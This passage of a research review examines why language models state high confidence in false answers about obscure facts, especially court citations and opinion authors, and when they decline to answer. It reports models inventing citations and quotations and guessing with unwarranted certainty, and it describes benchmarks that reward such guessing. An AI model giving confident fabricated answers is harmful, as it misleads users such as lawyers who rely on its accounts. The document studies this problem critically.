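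The Saudi results fit the idea that stated confidence hardly responds to obscurity, but they cover only two laws and don't include a prominence index. The laws also differ in ways that could affect the answers. For example, several Saudi deadlines appear only in separate regulations, and models often assigned them to articles of the law itself. Because of limits on free accounts, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, including just 55 from Gemini.

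### Parents, films and toys

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on other kinds of facts. They asked two versions of GPT-3.5 about celebrities and their parents. "Who is A's mother?" starts with the celebrity, while "Name a child of B" starts with the less famous parent. Both questions are about the same relationship, but text about celebrities usually describes it starting with the celebrity.

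The models had to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. The researchers also divided the answers into confident and unconfident ones by the average log probability of their tokens:

| Model and question | Right | Said "certain" | Confident by token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, name the parent | 58% | 77% | 61% |
| ChatGPT, name the child | 13% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, name the parent | 55% | 64% | 79% |
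| GPT-3.5 Instruct, name the child | 15% | 40% | 14% |

Both measures of confidence were lower in the harder direction. The models still said "certain" about two fifths of the time, roughly three times as often as they were right, while confidence measured by token probability was close to their accuracy. Ni and colleagues conclude that models judge the limits of their knowledge better on less common questions, especially when confidence is measured by token probability.

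That conclusion depends heavily on how they scored the answers. They counted a judgment as good if the model was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, and they chose the probability cutoff separately for each set of questions. ChatGPT was wrong on 87% of the rare questions, so calling every answer unconfident would have scored 87%. Its token probabilities scored 88%. On the more familiar parent questions, calling every answer confident would have scored 58%, and token probabilities scored 77%. Token probabilities therefore added much more information on the familiar questions than on the rare ones. The fall from 61% to 7% also comes partly from changing the cutoff.

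In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens, without a cutoff. They asked six models who directed a film or performed a song, and asked three of them where a basketball player was born. They measured prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about the film, song or player.

Confidence rose with prominence in all fifteen combinations of model and topic, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.26. These are partial correlations that hold constant how popular the model's answer was and how often the question's subject and the answer appeared together on Wikipedia. A famous film usually appears alongside its director in more articles, so holding that count constant probably removes much of prominence's effect. The simple correlation could be considerably stronger.

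Stated confidence was even flatter in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which tested whether recommended products existed in a catalog. Its four models recommended films, local businesses and toys on Amazon. Between 97% and 99% of the recommended films existed, but only 39% to 51% of the toys did. Mean confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every model and catalog. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys by 24 to 43 points.

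The models may have interpreted "confidence" differently from the researcher. The instructions asked for confidence in a recommendation, which could mean how much the customer would like the product rather than whether it existed. Instructions that mentioned the catalog raised Llama's mean confidence on local businesses from 75% to 86% but lowered Claude's from 67% to 53%. A lawyer asking for "confidence" in a precedent could face the same ambiguity, since the number might describe how well the case supports an argument rather than whether the case exists.

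The prominence of the answer can matter as well as the prominence of the question's subject. Abdallah and colleagues gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and grouped the results by how popular the chosen option was. Accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular, while average confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. Much of the drop in accuracy comes from the design, because the researchers deliberately made many of the wrong options more popular than the right one, but the models' confidence barely reflected it.

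*TailNLG* (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model, and found that it was higher for the names of little-known entities than for those of well-known ones. But this measures how familiar a model is with a name, and a model could be unfamiliar with a name and still be confident in a false fact about it.

GPT-5.4 seems to adjust its claims somewhat when a subject is obscure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested what models know about 600 entities and measured each entity's prominence by the number of statements about it on Wikidata. GPT-5.4 recalled 39% of the facts about the most prominent entities and 24% about the least prominent, but the share of its claims that were correct fell only from 79% to 76%. For DeepSeek V3.2, recall fell from 36% to 26% and the share of correct claims from 63% to 51%.

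If the study counted correct claims the same way for both measures, dividing recall by the share of claims that were correct gives the number of claims each model made per known fact. GPT-5.4 made about 49 claims for every 100 known facts about prominent entities and 32 for obscure ones. DeepSeek went from 57 to 52, so it said almost as much about obscure entities and got more of it wrong. The experiment did not measure confidence, and GPT-5.4 may have made fewer claims about obscure entities only because it recalled fewer facts, without having low confidence in any of them.

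## Why are models confident about things they barely saw?

Researchers have several explanations for why models seem so confident about facts they barely saw in training. Some of these explain only why the answers are false. They also need to explain the high confidence, because a false answer given with 5% confidence would usefully warn the reader that it may be wrong.

### A better-known answer takes over

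A model that doesn't know who directed a film might name a more famous director, or someone often mentioned with the film, such as its producer. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni and colleagues looked for both kinds of mistake in questions about 10,964 films, 2,157 songs and 13,309 basketball players. They measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

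| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers more popular than the right one (five open models) | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Wrong answers that appear with the subject more often than the right one does (five open models) | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |
| Median language editions of the right answer when ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median language editions of ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |

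Ni and colleagues report that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, and conclude that models favor familiar names. But a wrong answer chosen without regard to popularity would be more popular than the correct one about half the time. By that standard, the film and song results show little preference for popular names, and the directors ChatGPT wrongly named tended to be more obscure than the real ones. The birthplace results do show a clear preference for well-known places. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong answers named only about 1,150 different places, and the typical one was a well-known city.

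Naming a big city is a sensible guess because many players come from big cities, but the models are too confident in it. ChatGPT got 35% of the birthplaces right with a mean confidence of 79%, and Llama-3-8B got 13% right with a mean confidence of 60%.

Part of that confidence comes from the way Ni and colleagues measured it. They averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If a model gives "Los" a probability of 20% and then "Angeles" 99%, the average is about 60%, but the probability of the whole answer is only about 20%. Measured this way, average confidence in wrong answers was 77%, compared with 32% when they used repeated sampling.

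Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of articles that mention both the subject and the answer (rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.66). In the open models, confidence also rose with the popularity of the wrong answer (0.01 to 0.31), but not in ChatGPT. Averaging may also explain some of this, because the later parts of a famous name are easy to predict.

Neither pattern held for basketball. Ni and colleagues suggest that players and their birthplaces rarely appear in the same article, and that most wrong answers were big cities, which differed little in popularity.

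These correlations can't show that fame causes the mistakes. Abdallah and colleagues tested this more directly with multiple-choice questions in which they changed only the wrong options. In one version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer, and in another all three were less popular. These are the models' accuracies on one set of questions:

| Model | Popular wrong options | Obscure wrong options |
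|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options did not lower the three small models' scores. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names can be easy to rule out when they have little to do with the question. But Claude and Gemini scored about nine points lower when the wrong options were popular, so popularity seems to have misled the stronger models.

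Abdallah and colleagues also argue that models often choose a famous wrong option even when they know the right answer. Across 22 models, about 29% of the errors with popular wrong options were on questions the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. But a model guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so most of that 29% could be luck.

### Too many opinions by Justice Story

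This pattern also appears in law. Dahl and colleagues found that all four models credited far too many Supreme Court opinions to a few justices. Llama 2 tended to name Justice Joseph Story, and PaLM 2 tended to name Justice John McLean.

McLean is better known for dissents, including one in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans. His name may therefore often appear beside cases in which another justice wrote the majority opinion. A model that had learned only that a justice is associated with a case could easily credit a dissenter with the majority opinion.

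A model can name one justice too often without being overconfident. Suppose Story wrote 30% of the opinions in some period and nobody else wrote more than 20%. If a model knows only the period, its best guess is always Story. With the randomness in its answers turned off, it would therefore credit Story with every opinion and be right 30% of the time. Its confidence would still be perfectly calibrated if it named Story in 30% of random samples.

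The models' confidence was much higher than their accuracy. Llama 2 named the right justice 12% of the time, but its estimated mean confidence was as high as 57%. Dahl and colleagues link the large calibration errors on questions about courts and authors to the models' tendency to give the best-known answers too often. That tendency explains which wrong answer a model gives, but it doesn't fully explain why the model assigns that answer such a high probability.

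### Estimating how many facts are missing

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* starts from facts that are missing from the training text. Nobody can count these directly, so the proof relies on the Good-Turing estimate of their share.

Suppose a training text consists of ten sentences about who wrote court opinions. Four are about Brown, three are about Roe, and one is about each of three little-known cases. If we remove each sentence in turn, the fact it states is missing from the remaining nine in three of the ten trials, once for each little-known case. This suggests that an eleventh sentence would have about a 30% chance of stating a fact that is not in the first ten.

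The same reasoning works in general. Let p_i be the probability that a sentence states fact i. The chance that n sentences all miss this fact is (1 − p_i)^n, and the chance that exactly one of them states it is n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding up over all facts gives:

expected chance that the next sentence states a missing fact = Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)^n

expected share of sentences whose fact appears once = Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

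The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p_i in each term, which is close to 1 for any rare fact. For example, suppose one famous fact makes up half of all sentences and fifty obscure facts make up 1% each. After 100 sentences, the first sum is 18.3% and the second is 18.5%.

Kalai and Vempala then ask what a calibrated model would do about the missing facts. They use a special kind of calibration, which compares the model with real text. If a model is calibrated, all the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

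In the example, about 18% of new sentences would state a missing fact, so a calibrated model must give about 18% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true. If the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of the 18% goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, the following holds:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7 / √n

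The proof assumes an unchanging world and training documents drawn independently from it, each with at most one fact and no errors. It also assumes that the model writes freely, without a question to answer. The training text must contain no clues about the missing facts, so that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A weaker version allows some statements to be more likely than others.

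The bound works only when each fact has a great many false alternatives. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which leaves almost nothing of the bound. The later proof by Kalai and colleagues covers questions and "I don't know" answers, and it replaces this term with 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. The new term is only half a point for birthdays. It is 25 points when there are nine justices to choose from, but less than one point when a question about a district judge has 300 plausible wrong names. The theory therefore applies better to lower-court judges than to Supreme Court justices.

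The later bound also needs a lot of data, because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N) / √N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

Neither bound covers facts that usually appear several times. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles are in this group, since even a paper that nobody cites may appear on its author's website and in several indexes. They suggest that invented references may come from a model's limited capacity to store facts. For a much-cited court case, the Good-Turing argument could still apply to the opinion's author but not to the year, because citations usually include the year without naming the author.

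### Wrong but unsure

The Good-Turing argument explains false answers but not high confidence. A calibrated model that has no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. If it must name a date, it will usually be wrong, but its answers will vary across repeated samples, which reveals its uncertainty. PaLM 2 showed this uncertainty when it invented citations for district court cases, since the citations changed almost every time.

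Models probably develop high confidence mostly during post-training, which turns them into assistants after pretraining has taught them to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions at the two stages. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

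A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, nor does a program that answers from a fixed list and declines all other questions. Neither is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. In the example, real text states missing facts 18% of the time. If a model assigns that 18% probability to "I don't know" instead, its miscalibration rises to about 18% and the lower bound falls to zero.

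Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to prevent hallucinations in these models, because the proof holds even when the text includes such examples.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests don't deduct points for wrong answers, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

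Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how this scoring can count against a simple remedy. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. For the remedy, each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. The published scores imply these percentages:

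| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with remedy | Wrong with remedy | Declined with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The remedy removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones, but GPT-5 would score seven points lower in a ranking by accuracy. GPT-5 often had a way to detect its uncertainty, because its two answers frequently disagreed on questions it got wrong. By default, it gave one answer anyway.

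Telling the models about penalties only partly reduced their overconfidence. They declined to answer more often when told they would get more credit for declining. But under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models scored lower without the remedy than they would have by declining every question.

The experiment shows what accuracy scores reward, but not that these scores made the models overconfident. To show that, researchers would have to train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. The scoring argument also explains guessing better than high stated confidence. A model could guess a judge's name and add that it is only 10% sure, and an ordinary accuracy test would give it the same score as if it had left that out.

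*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) connects the scoring argument to the Good-Turing estimate mathematically. It studies how much a model can gain by declining to answer when every question has two possible answers. If the confidence threshold is 50% or lower, the model gains nothing, because even a random guess meets the threshold. Above 50%, the gain depends on how the facts are related.

If the facts have no pattern, the smallest loss a model can guarantee is the expected share of questions whose answers are missing from its training data. A model achieves this by answering what it has seen and declining the rest. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer scores ten points less than a right one, and declining scores one point less. Guessing on a missing fact therefore loses five points on average, compared with one for declining.

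### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

To decline at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break down a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Some of these patterns indicated whether the model recognized an athlete or a film as something it could recall facts about.

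Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns in a base model, which had only been pretrained, but the same patterns also influenced whether the chat version refused to answer. The researchers conclude that chat training probably made use of an existing mechanism. The patterns also disrupted the parts of the model that normally carry facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer.

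A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked about. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) describes 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal steps behind a model's answers. They found "known answer" features that produced hallucinations when they activated at the wrong time. If a familiar name alone can activate such a feature, a model may answer a question about a famous case even though it never learned the answer.

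The Bielik study compared name familiarity and factual reliability in four models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It used Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians that were famous, real but obscure, or invented with plausible names. It concludes that the way activity spreads through a model distinguishes familiarity with a name from factual reliability. It also notes that a measure covering the whole network could miss a signal that exists in only a few patterns.

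Court cases would be harder to test this way because their names are formulaic. A model might recognize an invented name like "United States v. 31 Crates of Sardines" as readily as the name of the real herring roe case. If it was reacting only to "United States v.", it would answer questions about both cases instead of declining.

### Obscure cases and half-known ones

The explanations differ on which cases should produce the most overconfidence. In an obscure case, such as the one about herring roe, the case name and the opinion's author both appear rarely. A half-known case has a familiar name, but some of its facts appear much less often. For example, judges constantly cite *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* but seldom mention that Justice Rehnquist wrote the opinion.

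| Explanation | Obscure case | Half-known case |
|---|---|---|
| A better-known answer takes over | The model guesses a common name, with high confidence if there are few candidates | The model names someone associated with the case, such as a dissenter |
| Facts are missing from the training text | Many false answers, but with low confidence | No prediction if the fact usually appears several times |
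| Tests reward guessing | The model guesses instead of declining | The model guesses instead of declining |
| A familiar name triggers an answer | The model declines, unless the name looks familiar | The model gives a confident answer even if it lacks the fact |

Only the familiarity explanation clearly predicts more overconfidence about half-known cases than about obscure ones. GPT-4's answers about who wrote an opinion fit that prediction. Its overconfidence was largest for the Supreme Court, at up to 45 points, judging by the calibration errors that Dahl and colleagues report. But the small number of justices to choose from could also explain this.

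Birthplaces avoid this problem, because the possible cities are the same for every player. Ni and colleagues analyzed confidence in wrong birthplaces for three of their six models, and all three were more confident when the player was better known. The rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.17, though, and they ranged from −0.01 to 0.11 for films and songs. So familiarity with a question's subject seems to explain only a small part of why a model is more confident in some wrong answers than others.

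## Do models decline to answer more often on obscure cases?

When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 for citations in 2023, it declined far more often on lower-court cases than on Supreme Court cases. But it almost never declined to say who wrote an opinion, however obscure the case. In newer legal tests, most models still answer when they should decline, though none of these tests compares famous cases with obscure ones.

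### When GPT-4 declined

A response counted as an abstention if the model pleaded ignorance or claimed that it was unable to answer. The prompts did not offer this option. The citation prompt demanded the citation and nothing else, and all three worked examples supplied one. GPT-4 declined anyway, more often the lower the court:

| GPT-4, citations, with worked examples | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
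|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 17.5% | 52.7% | 72.9% |
| Wrong | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| Right | 13.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Right, as a share of the citations it gave | 16.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Declined, as a share of the questions it did not get right | 20% | 53% | 73% |

GPT-4's hallucination rate was lowest for the district courts because of these refusals. Of the roughly 1,350 citations it did supply for district court cases, about five were correct.

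The last row leaves out the questions GPT-4 got right, because it had no reason to decline those. Of the remaining questions, GPT-4 declined one in five about the Supreme Court and nearly three in four about the district courts. So it declined more often on the lower courts both because it got fewer questions right and because it declined a larger share of the rest.

GPT-4 may have declined some questions because they were ambiguous rather than because the cases were obscure. The citation prompt gave only a case's name, and a name like "United States v. Johnson" fits many lower-court cases. Dahl and colleagues report abstentions by court, not by PageRank, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 declined more often on obscure Supreme Court cases than on famous ones.

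The pattern also depends heavily on the question and on the worked examples. These are GPT-4's abstention rates on four tasks:

| Task | Worked examples | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is its citation? | no | 9.5% | 25.3% | 38.6% |
| What is its citation? | yes | 17.5% | 52.7% | 72.9% |
| Quote the opinion | no | 68.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Quote the opinion | yes | 14.6% | 36.3% | 25.7% |
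| Name a case it cites | no | 0.7% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Name a case it cites | yes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | no | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | yes | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-4 named an author in at least 99.5% of cases, and 80% to 96% of those names were wrong. It also hardly ever declined to name a case that the opinion cites, although it was wrong at least 83% of the time. That task, like the first, requires a volume, a reporter and a page, so a general reluctance to invent citations doesn't explain why GPT-4 declined the first task so much more often.

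Dahl and colleagues used worked examples partly to get around the reluctance to answer that developers train into commercial models. GPT-4 declined to quote almost every lower-court opinion until it was given example quotations, and then it invented most of the quotations it produced. For citations, however, the examples roughly doubled its refusals.

Those extra refusals helped only in the lower courts. For district court cases, GPT-4's wrong citations fell from 61% to 27%, and it lost almost no correct citations because it knew very few to begin with. For Supreme Court cases, correct answers fell from 28.4% to 13.6%, while wrong ones rose from 62.1% to 68.9%.

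The other models declined less. Without examples, GPT-3.5 declined to give a citation for 4% of Supreme Court cases, 20% of appeals cases and 30% of district court cases. With examples, it declined for no more than about 5% of cases at any level. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 never declined to give a citation. Of the four models, only the two from OpenAI declined more often on lower-court citations.

### Real cases and invented ones

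When Dahl and colleagues asked whether a case existed, they required a yes or a no. Besides real cases, they used invented ones with plausible names, such as SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262. The table shows how often each model said yes when it had seen no worked examples:

| Model | Real: Supreme Court | Real: appeals | Real: district | Invented: Supreme Court | Invented: appeals | Invented: district |
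|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.6% | 76.3% | 82.6% | 0% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 66.1% | 79.9% | 96.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 17.1% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| Llama 2 | 69.7% | 84.3% | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Dahl and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the real cases and at most 7% of the invented ones, and Llama 2 also told them apart well. These results contradict their conclusion that the two models "simply prefer to deny the existence of any case, real or fake". That description fits Llama 2 only when it was given worked examples and denied every real case. The last example was an invented case with the answer "No", and Llama 2 may have copied that answer.

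If someone were checking a brief in which half the district court cases were invented, a "yes" from GPT-4 would be right about 93% of the time, while one from GPT-3.5 would be right 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

GPT-4 may have told the invented cases from the real ones by their odd names, without any knowledge of the real cases. SolarFlare Technologies sounds like a made-up modern company, while many of the real cases are more than a century old. A harder test would invent cases by swapping the parties of real cases from the same court and decade.

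Three of the models accepted invented cases more often when the court was lower. PaLM 2 rejected most invented Supreme Court cases but accepted about two thirds of the invented appeals cases. A cautious model would do the reverse, since it has less information for judging an unfamiliar district court case.

GPT-4 also declined to name a case's author far less often than it denied that a case existed. It denied the existence of 20.4% of the real Supreme Court cases but declined to name an author for only 0.4%. If both tasks used the same 5,000 cases, as the study's description suggests, GPT-4 named an author for at least 20% of the cases while denying, in the other task, that they existed. The share is at least 23% for appeals cases and at least 17% for district court cases.

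### Naming precedents from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on questions built from 1,000 American court opinions of the past decade. In one example, a passenger's lawyer wants precedents for challenging evidence from a warrantless car search by New Jersey police. The model must name, from memory, the cases that the court cited in the real opinion. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100 on this task.

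With scores this low, a cautious model would decline most of the time. Chen and colleagues measured how often models failed by naming something specific, which they call the misleading answer rate:

misleading answer rate = low-scoring responses that name a case or citation / all low-scoring responses

A response is low-scoring if it gets 40 points or fewer out of 100. The calculation covers three tasks: listing the precedents, completing a partial list, and identifying a case from an anonymized description. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini.

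Some of these "misleading" answers were probably useful. For the two tasks with lists, the score is twice the number of matching citations divided by the combined length of the model's list and the court's. If the court cited fourteen cases and the model names three of them and nothing else, it scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 14), or 35%, so three correct precedents count as a misleading answer. A real and relevant case that the court did not cite also counts as a mistake.

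The third task even rewards guessing, a problem Kalai and colleagues found in other benchmarks. Naming the wrong case earns two of five points, and giving no answer earns none. A model that names a wrong case every time would therefore score 40 out of 100, and 18 of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44. The instructions for all three tasks were also to list relevant cases directly.

Even so, the models declined in only a small share of their failures. To see whether clearer instructions would help, Chen and colleagues told three open models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation, and to explain the legal issue without one instead. They gave each model the 9,798 questions from the two list tasks, with and without this instruction:

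| Model | Misleading answers, original prompt | Misleading answers, told not to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 62.7% |

The share of correct citations stayed near zero under both prompts, so these models should have declined nearly every question, but none declined more than 37%.

Chen and colleagues did not vary prominence. But their questions come from the Caselaw Access Project, which also publishes PageRank percentiles for cases, so a researcher could check whether the models declined more often when the court had relied on obscure precedents.

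### When the right holding is missing

A model can also decline by rejecting every answer offered. *Commit or Abstain?*, a study from October 2026, tested this with the 5,314 passages from American court opinions in the CaseHOLD test set. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose that case's holding from five short statements. The study added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

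In one item, a court declines to introduce a remedy that seems fairer only in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. When the answer choices no longer included the correct holding, all six generative models tested (ordinary language models that answer in text) chose a holding about claims raised too late.

The study also tested four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text.

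| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
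| d1-ultra | decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks when the right holding was missing, but it also rejected the right holding in a quarter of the items that had one. It declined to answer more readily than the other models, but it was not especially good at distinguishing items that lacked the right holding from items that included it. Its "none" probability separated them with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.887 for pplx-decider. Someone using pplx-decider could make it more cautious by accepting "none" at a lower probability.

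In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the items that did not include the correct one. Its stated confidence in these wrong picks averaged 91%.

The study compared Gemini's answers with those of pplx-decider on 3,720 items and accepted an answer only if both models chose it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, while correct answers hardly changed (78.5% and 78.0%). However, unnecessary checks, where an item went to a person even though the right holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 100 items, 9.7 extra checks prevent 9.0 wrong citations, so the trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation does at least 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary check, as it surely does for a lawyer who could face sanctions.

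A small model can also learn when to abstain from a decision model. The study trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that runs on a single workstation, to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items without ever showing it the right answers. For comparison, it trained another copy on the right answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was there | AUROC | ECE |
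|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.658 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.777 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on right answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.889 | 0.023 |
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 | 0.056 |

After about 90 minutes of training, the first copy behaved almost exactly like Jev and was better calibrated. A law firm could run such a model without sending client documents to an outside company, but the copy also repeats Jev's mistakes. The untrained model made the fewest wrong picks, but only because it chose "none" for most items of both kinds, so counting wrong picks alone would have made it look like the safest model.

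The study did not vary the prominence of the cases, and CaseHOLD mostly tests reading. On a sample of 406 items that each included the right holding, removing the cited case's citation lowered the models' scores by at most about five points. The study also tested memory by showing the models only that citation and the five holdings. In this version, Gemini chose correctly 74% of the time, pplx-decider 71% and GPT-4o mini 35%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Adding a "none" option to this version and sorting the cited cases by citation count would directly test whether models abstain more on obscure cases.

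### Leaving out the article number

A model can sometimes answer a question and decline only the part it is unsure of. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exam and asked them to reason step by step. The instructions did not ask for citations, but on the 118 civil-law questions the models cited specific articles of law in 71% to 96% of their responses. Many of the cited articles were not the one that governed the question.

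Liao then added one sentence, which said that a model unsure of the exact article number could reason without naming one:

| Model | Cited an article, original prompt | Cited an article, added sentence | Right answers, original prompt | Right answers, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.7% | 4.9% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.5% | 5.1% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.7% | 5.3% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
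| Qwen3.6 Flash | 96.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

Three of the models almost stopped citing articles, though they usually still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". Their exam results hardly changed. The drop in citations was a far larger effect than Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without a citation, whereas in *LegalCiteBench* the citation was the answer.

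Qwen still cited articles much more often than the other models, and it also knew them better. In a separate test that allowed up to three guesses, it named the governing article for 42% of the questions, while the others did so for 5% to 7%. That fits the idea that models cite fewer articles when they know less, but the comparison covers only four models. Liao did not check whether Qwen dropped mainly the article numbers it would have got wrong.

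When Liao asked GPT-4o mini to recite each governing article in full and told it not to guess, it expressed uncertainty every time, although it had cited articles in 90% of its exam answers. These results only weakly contradict each other, because a lawyer may know which article covers a subject without being able to recite it, and the exam prompt had no instruction against guessing. But they show that how often a model expresses uncertainty can depend heavily on the wording of a request.

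Liao did not measure how well known the articles are, so the experiment can't show whether models were more likely to drop the numbers of obscure ones.

### How often leading models guess

The models in these legal tests were mostly small or inexpensive. For the strongest ones, the best recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in law, health, business, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, defines the hallucination rate differently from Dahl and colleagues:

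hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This measure is how often a model guesses on the questions it doesn't get right. When given worked examples in 2023, GPT-4 guessed on 80% of such citation questions for Supreme Court cases, 47% for courts of appeals cases and 27% for district court cases.

The rate now varies widely among leading models. In October 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

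OpenAI's models now guess much less often than they used to. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had cut the rate from 92% to 51% with only a modest rise in accuracy, so most of the improvement came from declining more often. The 51% predates the October version of the question set, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so it is not strictly comparable with the October rates for Gemini and Claude.

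The test also gives a net score, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. If this is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, it is possible to work out roughly how two of the models answered:

| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% |
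| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Claude answered more questions correctly and would rank first on an ordinary accuracy test, but Gemini scored higher because it gave less than a third as many wrong answers.

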